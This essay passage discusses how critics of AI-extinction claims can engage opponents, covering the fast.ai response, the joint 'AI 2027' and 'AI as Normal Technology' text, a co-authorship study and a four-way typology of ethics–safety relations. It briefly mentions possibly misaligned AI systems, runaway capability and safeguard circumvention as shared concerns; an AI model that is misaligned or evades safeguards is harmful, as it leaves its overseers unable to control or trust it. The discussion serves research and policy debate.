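Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had nobody to negotiate with over the May 2023 extinction statement, which people could sign or ignore. They published their answer the day the statement came out, on the website of Howard's organisation, fast.ai. It was under 1,000 words long, and they needed to read very little to write it.

They objected to almost every phrase in the sentence. "Risks from AI" suggested a machine acting by itself, so they asked about people who use AI negligently or maliciously. "Extinction" singled out one danger, though the center's own preamble mentioned others. They conceded that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would wipe out humanity. They then asked whether there is anywhere "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

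The statement gave no reasons, so they had to guess what its signatories believed. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off, and based much of their case about urgency on that assumption. A technologist spending a sabbatical on AI risk soon wrote a detailed reply contesting this point. He argued that many experts expected very capable AI within a few decades, and that a distant problem may still be urgent if it is hard enough.

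The technologist gave separate sections of his reply to two of the more rhetorical passages. In one, Lazar and colleagues warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also to be trusted as firefighters. In the other, they told the industry's signatories to close their data centres at once if they really believed current systems might kill everyone. The technologist answered the second reasonably well, arguing that a company that shut down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. He didn't address the question about a democratic majority.

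An opponent will usually answer the sentences that look easiest, so a critic who wants a reply to her main question should cut any remarks about motives. She also can't choose who replies. Pinker and Alexander each got a reply from the person they had addressed, but people who sign a one-sentence statement haven't promised to defend it.

### From a debate to a joint text

Narayanan then tried two more of the five responses. In April 2025 he and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. *AI 2027* came out the same month, and its authors replied in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, writing that the strongest response they could offer was "our entire corpus". From an opponent in a debate, that answer is a clear example of the reading burden. But they accepted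 that they also owed their readers something more targeted, and they thanked Kapoor and Narayanan for their effort in three earlier debates with members of the team.

One of those was a podcast, Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), on which Narayanan talked with Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, for 72 minutes. The title framed the choice as "Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology". Whoever chose it, it gave Narayanan a claim of his own to defend, whereas a title like "Will AI Kill Us All?" would have left him only to deny someone else's. It is still an either-or question, one of the things Pinker dislikes about debates. A critic negotiating terms can ask for such wording, and for time to explain her own view before anyone questions her, and she should get both in writing.

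In November 2025 the two teams published a joint text. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list eleven points of agreement, and Asterisk, the magazine that carried it, includes an account of how they arrived at them:

1. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, talked to members of both teams at conferences and elsewhere.
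2. In July he, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed to find any.
3. Carlini wrote a first draft based on his conversations.
4. The others rewrote it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views.
5. The group went on to work on measurements that could show early which team's future is arriving.

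They also began by defining their most disputed term, "strong AGI", as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams then agreed that AI will be a fairly normal technology until such systems exist, and that the world would be far from normal if somebody built and deployed them within the next decade. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that developers should accept independent audits, and that governments should watch for rapid improvement that companies keep secret.

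Kokotajlo's team expects a sudden leap in capability when AI systems automate AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need to learn from the real world to hold progress back. They also disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal, and about whether other safeguards could work on a very powerful system whose goals were wrong. They gave no joint estimate of the chance of extinction.

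The text by Kapoor and colleagues answers Maréchal's objection that she couldn't honestly campaign alongside people worried about extinction. They state their separate views under many of the shared points, so a reader can see that they support the same measure for different reasons, and nobody has to pretend to share the others' reasons.

Agreement between opponents doesn't make a claim true, though. Both teams were looking at the same AI systems in 2025, and both underestimated them. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by October 2026, as Alexander mentions in his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in fluid mathematics. They also thought that AI would not operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI arrived, but OpenAI's agents were working for days without direction by the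 following summer.

These mistakes still count in the method's favour, because the authors made claims specific enough to be wrong. By contrast, almost anyone, including people who expect the end of the world, could agree with their statement that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. The most useful sentence for an outsider may be in a footnote, where Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI begins to improve itself recursively. A critic and her opponent could each write a sentence like that without meeting. It would also supply the checkable bet that Pinker asked for, which is otherwise hard to arrange because nobody could collect their winnings after extinction.

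Psychologists and philosophers sometimes call this way of working adversarial collaboration. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues used it for an essay about predictions of AI progress, but they are faculty and students in the same laboratory at Boston University. People who already work together can do this fairly easily. An ethics scholar and a safety researcher who know each other only from insults on social media would need somebody like Carlini, whom both sides trusted to write the first draft.

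### How rarely the two fields write together

Such people are scarce, according to Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't really about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of the papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5 percent) matched both.

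The co-authorship analysis covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. Of these links, 83.1 percent were between authors in the same field, and the share rose to 90.7 percent when the 400 best-connected authors were removed. The analysis then traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. To see what chance would produce, it shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors while keeping the network the same.

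| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the fields that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Chains that pass through the top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a tiny elite and would collapse without it. This is less striking in light of their own comparison with random labels, where the top 1 percent still carry more than half of the chains, and removing 100 people eliminates the chains just as completely. Most of the fragility seems to arise because a few prolific authors connect much of AI research in general. The last row is better evidence of a divide, though the divide is moderate. About a fifth fewer pairs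 are within reach of each other than chance would predict.

The study also leaves out journals, preprints and magazine articles, so it would have missed the joint text by Kapoor and colleagues. It counts two people as strangers if they read each other closely but never publish together. Still, a critic who wants to write with an opponent will probably have no mutual co-author to introduce them.

Roytburg and Miller want conferences to run joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest shared tests. For example, a model might pass only if it resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. Either proposal would give researchers a reason to meet even if some of them refuse to debate extinction.

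### Critical bridging and its risks

In a March 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of handling the divide between ethics and safety. One is *radical confrontation*, which means trying mainly to discredit the other side. They think it can be valuable when it rests on careful scholarship, because it brings out hidden assumptions and shows whose evidence people treat as authoritative. In hasty blog posts and social media exchanges, it tends to turn into personal attacks, which put off newcomers and drown out people who are unsure.

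They labelled most of the papers in their sample as *disengagement*, which often passes for neutrality or a focus on technical work. It avoids conflict for a while, but it leaves each side with a caricature of the other, such as the idea that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. *Compartmentalised coexistence* looks friendlier. The two sides share a conference or a panel, and each states its own priorities without challenging the other's. Whittaker's panel with Tegmark was probably an example, since she used her time to talk about privacy. Problems that belong to both fields may go unexamined, and each side may borrow the other's vocabulary without changing what it does.

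They prefer *critical bridging*, in which people map their disagreements openly and work together where they can. This can include adversarial workshops and debates, so a critic who accepts a well-designed debate may be practicing critical bridging as they define it. They concentrate on problems that both fields already study, several of which they identified from the titles and abstracts of the 3,550 papers in their sample. These include explaining a system's decisions, writing benchmarks that measure what they are supposed to, and preventing misuse.

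One of the two authors did all the sorting, and a shared topic is only an opportunity to collaborate. The analysis can't show that bridging produces better research or laws than confrontation, because the authors didn't compare the results of the two approaches. They also deliberately set aside the deepest disagreements, such as those about the nature of AI and about longtermism. That is a sensible way to get two groups working on benchmarks. But a critic invited to debate extinction is being asked about one of the questions they set aside, so offering to collaborate on benchmarks would change the subject.

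Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their preference could lead them to undervalue confrontation where compromise would do harm. They mention diluted regulation and "ethics- or safety-washing", in which an organisation advertises its concern without changing its conduct. Suppose an AI company pays for a workshop at which its critics and its safety staff agree on ten principles. The company puts the principles on its website and releases its next model as scheduled. The critics have given up their independence without changing the company's plans. They could have learned beforehand that this would happen by asking the company which decision an agreement would change.

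Some disagreements also have no middle position. If one side wants to ban a system and the other wants to release it with monitoring, they can agree on how to describe the choice, but somebody still has to make it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not settle how to recognise when bridging must give way to political negotiation. For an individual critic, a practical sign is that each new draft of a joint text is easier to sign because it contains less to disagree with.

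### Questions for an invited critic

A critic who has just received an invitation can work through these questions in order:

1. **Was the invitation private or public?** You can decline a private one in two lines. If somebody challenged you publicly, expect people to notice your silence, and give a reason.
2. **Will the event happen without you?** If it won't, declining prevents whatever harm you think it would do. If it will, find out who would take your place.
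3. **Which words in the question do you reject?** Propose a different wording. If the organiser won't change it, ask for two minutes at the start to say what is wrong with it.
4. **What one change would make you say yes?** Write it down before you reply. If the organiser agrees to it and you still don't want to go, it wasn't your reason.
5. **Have you already answered the argument in print?** If so, send the link. If not, ask your opponent to name one text, read it, and decide whether you could reply in 1,000 words.
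6. **Where will your answer appear?** Ask the challenger to publish it for his own readers, and offer to do the same for him.
7. **Is there a narrower question that you and your opponent both want answered?** If there is, find a go-between and suggest a joint text. Before you start, each of you should write down what evidence would change your mind.
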